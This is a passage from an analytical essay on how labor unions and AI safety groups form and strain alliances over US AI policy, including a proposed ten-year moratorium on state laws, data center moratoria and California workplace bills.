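A shared opponent did more for these alliances than shared fears. Unions and safety groups worked together best against the ten-year moratorium, which threatened laws that each of them cared about and which they needed only to oppose. The alliance came under strain once Obernolte and Trahan's draft gave safety groups some of what they wanted and unions nothing. They would need a shared proposal to stay together, but so far they have produced only letters and principles.

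The best predictor of a union's position is how much an alliance would harm its members. SB 1047 would not have harmed actors and Weingarten's pause would do little harm to teachers at work, but the data center moratorium would have stopped electricians' projects. Safety groups behaved similarly. They signed the workers' letter to Congress, which required nothing of them, but did little to support California's workplace bills.

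A large alliance also needs a rule about who can block it from acting. The construction unions have an informal veto inside the AFL-CIO, as the dispute over data centers showed. Mills Rodrigo argues that the labor movement can't use the public's anger about data centers unless its unions agree or it overrides some of the most powerful ones. The Pro-Human AI Declaration avoided this problem by committing its signatories to very little.

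Trust matters most when one partner could make a separate deal, as safety groups could over pre-emption. A written promise from those groups to protect state workplace laws would reassure the unions. Sterri and Skjelbred's proposal to let workers suffer for the sake of a ban could damage that trust if organizers thought it was common among safety campaigners, although no safety organization seems to have adopted it. Trust can be lost quickly, as it was when Humans First relaunched as a conservative group.

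Money explains less about the unions' positions than their critics think. The teachers' union accepted money from AI companies, and its president still called for a pause. The construction unions also have grants and partnerships, but they would probably oppose a moratorium even without them, because their members need the work.
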